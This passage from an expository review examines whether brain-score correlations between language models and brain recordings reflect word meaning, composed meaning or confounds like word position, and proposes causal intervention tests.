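For the network with random weights, length and position alone explained 98% of the score in one experiment and 100% in the other. That removes the main reason for thinking an untrained transformer resembles the brain. In a third data set, recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in its sentence explained about 82% of the trained model's score.

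The objection is weaker against word meaning than against composed meaning. Fixed embeddings represent which words are related, and adding them roughly doubled the explained share in the first experiment, so brain scores do reflect meaning in this limited sense. The scores give much less reason to think that the model and the brain combine words in the same way, because the features that depend on context added less than ten percentage points. GPT-2 XL's own R² was also below 0.04, so the part left for composed meaning is very small in absolute terms. Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap might widen with many hours of recordings from each person.

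A larger comparison points to the same conclusion. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people hearing *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and held out whole sections of the story for testing. On average, fixed fastText embeddings predicted the recordings slightly better than a multilingual BERT did in all three languages. However, BERT's last layer explained activity that its input embeddings did not in 46 of 416 brain regions, and the reverse was true in none. Context thus contributed information, but too little for BERT to outperform good fixed embeddings. The design may have put BERT at a disadvantage, because the model received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while the listeners had heard the whole story so far.

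Yang and colleagues also computed surprisal at each layer. It fell steadily towards the end of the network, but the brain scores did not show the same pattern. How well a layer predicts brain responses is evidently different from how well it predicts words, which is one more reason not to infer a model's contents from its surprisal.

### The defence and the newer controls

Defenders can accept most of these corrections. Hadidi and colleagues themselves say that many studies avoid the faults they describe, and in their tests fixed embeddings still scored below every contextual model. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations with fMRI survive compressing the models' states to fewer dimensions and are specific to models trained on human language. Parra also found that the correlations depend on information about word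 position. This dependence fits the critics' account as well, although readers need word order to work out who did what.

The timing of brain responses provides a stronger reply. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the early layers of models such as Llama 3 8B best match the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers its later ones. The order held separately for the most expected and the least expected quarter of words, so predictability alone doesn't produce it. It isn't obvious that word position would produce it either. Yang and colleagues found no matching layer-by-layer progression across brain regions, but they used fMRI, which is too slow to follow changes within a second.

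Researchers now commonly hold out continuous stretches of the recording and report only what a model explains beyond simpler features. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), for example, reports the variance the model explains after accounting for the sound of the speech and the rate of words. It also compares its scores with how well one listener's brain activity predicts another's, which gives a realistic upper limit.

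Stricter tests can't show much about what explains the correlation between models and brain recordings if the analysis rarely finds that correlation in the first place. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) required models to beat scrambled text, time-shifted features and random numbers, among other controls, and to pass three further kinds of test. None of the 146 combined results passed, but only 35 of the 414 basic comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings even before controls were applied. Jia's checks did detect the word timing and some stable patterns in the brain data, and Jia limits the conclusion to the recordings and model features analysed.

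### Separating sentence structure from word meaning

To isolate sentence structure (bottom row of the table above), Feghhi and colleagues averaged a language model's states over 100 sentences with the same grammar and different words. Averaging largely cancels out the individual meanings and leaves what the sentences share. Adding these averages raised the explained share by about four percentage points in one experiment and five in the other. Sentence structure therefore seems to matter a little in these data, though an average over many sentences can't represent who did what in any one of them.

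An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, instead compared the rhythms of activity in models and brains. They played four-syllable Mandarin sentences, at four syllables a second, to 26 people with electrodes inside their brains. Each sentence had two phrases, so activity that follows phrases should repeat twice a second and activity that follows sentences once a second. They fed similar sequences to six models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and found individual units with the same rhythms. The match with the brain was stronger in the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language. Newer models did not consistently match better. Gemma 2 resembled the brain more than Gemma did, but Llama 3.1 resembled it less than Llama 2 did.

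But a rhythm can also come from the words. If every sentence has a noun in the same place, the response of a unit that responds to nouns will repeat once per sentence, even if the unit doesn't represent the sentence. An and colleagues compared their results with versions in which they shuffled the words within each sentence. Shuffling destroys the grammar, but it also stops nouns from recurring in the same place, so the comparison can't separate the effects of grammar and noun position. Sentences with the same structure but a varying order of word classes would separate these effects better.

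Neither method tests the kind of composed meaning found in "the customer that the waitress served". The 2026 comparison that focused on word order found that models captured its effect on brain responses poorly. So far, brain scores give much stronger support to the claim that text-trained models represent word meaning than to the claim that they represent events as people do.

### Holding information and using it

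A probe or an encoding model can show that information is present, but that information may barely affect the prediction, as with b in the invented example. Lee and colleagues suspected something similar in their models and looked at the attention weights. In GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-large, they located the component that attended most from the verb to its subject. When the roles were swapped, this component gave the subject a weight of 0.53 and the object 0.18 or 0.19 in GPT-2 small, and about 0.7 and 0.05 in RoBERTa-large. Since even the weakest model attended mainly to the right noun, they suggest that the models identify the roles correctly but fail to use them when judging the verb.

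This hypothesis is reasonable but has little support. In "which customer the waitress served", the subject is also the noun nearest the verb. A component that always attends to the nearest noun would produce the same weights without representing roles. The researchers also selected each component for its attention to the subject in these same sentences, so a high weight was partly guaranteed.

To show that a model uses the information in an internal state, researchers must change that state and observe what happens to the prediction. Lee and colleagues name two lines of work that could be applied to their sentences. Kevin Meng and colleagues disrupt a model's internal states and restore them one at a time to find which ones its factual answers depend on. Aryaman Arora and colleagues compare methods for finding the states behind a model's choice between grammatical and ungrammatical continuations.

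For swapped roles, a researcher could run the model on both versions of a sentence. Just before the verb in one version, they would replace the part of the state that a probe links to roles with the same part from the other version. If the surprisal of "served" moves towards its value in the other version, the model uses that part of its state to predict the verb. If the surprisal doesn't change, the probe found information that the model doesn't use for this prediction. The researcher could also copy a random part of the same size to check that the effect doesn't come from just disrupting the state.

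*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes training one model to lose its match with brain recordings while keeping its ability to model language, and another to strengthen the match. The strengthened model did significantly better on tests of meaning and grammar than a comparison model whose training had preserved the match. The brain recordings therefore added something useful to the model, but this training can change weights throughout the network, so the result doesn't show which information made the difference.

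A more targeted version could test the mismatch with "few". The surprisal of "mail" barely changes between "Most postmen carry mail" and "Few postmen carry mail", but the model's internal states may differ more. A researcher could measure that difference across many sentences, double or triple it inside the model, and recompute the predictions for new sentences. If "mail" became less likely and "oil" more likely after "Few postmen carry", the model would already represent something about quantity but give it too little weight in its predictions.
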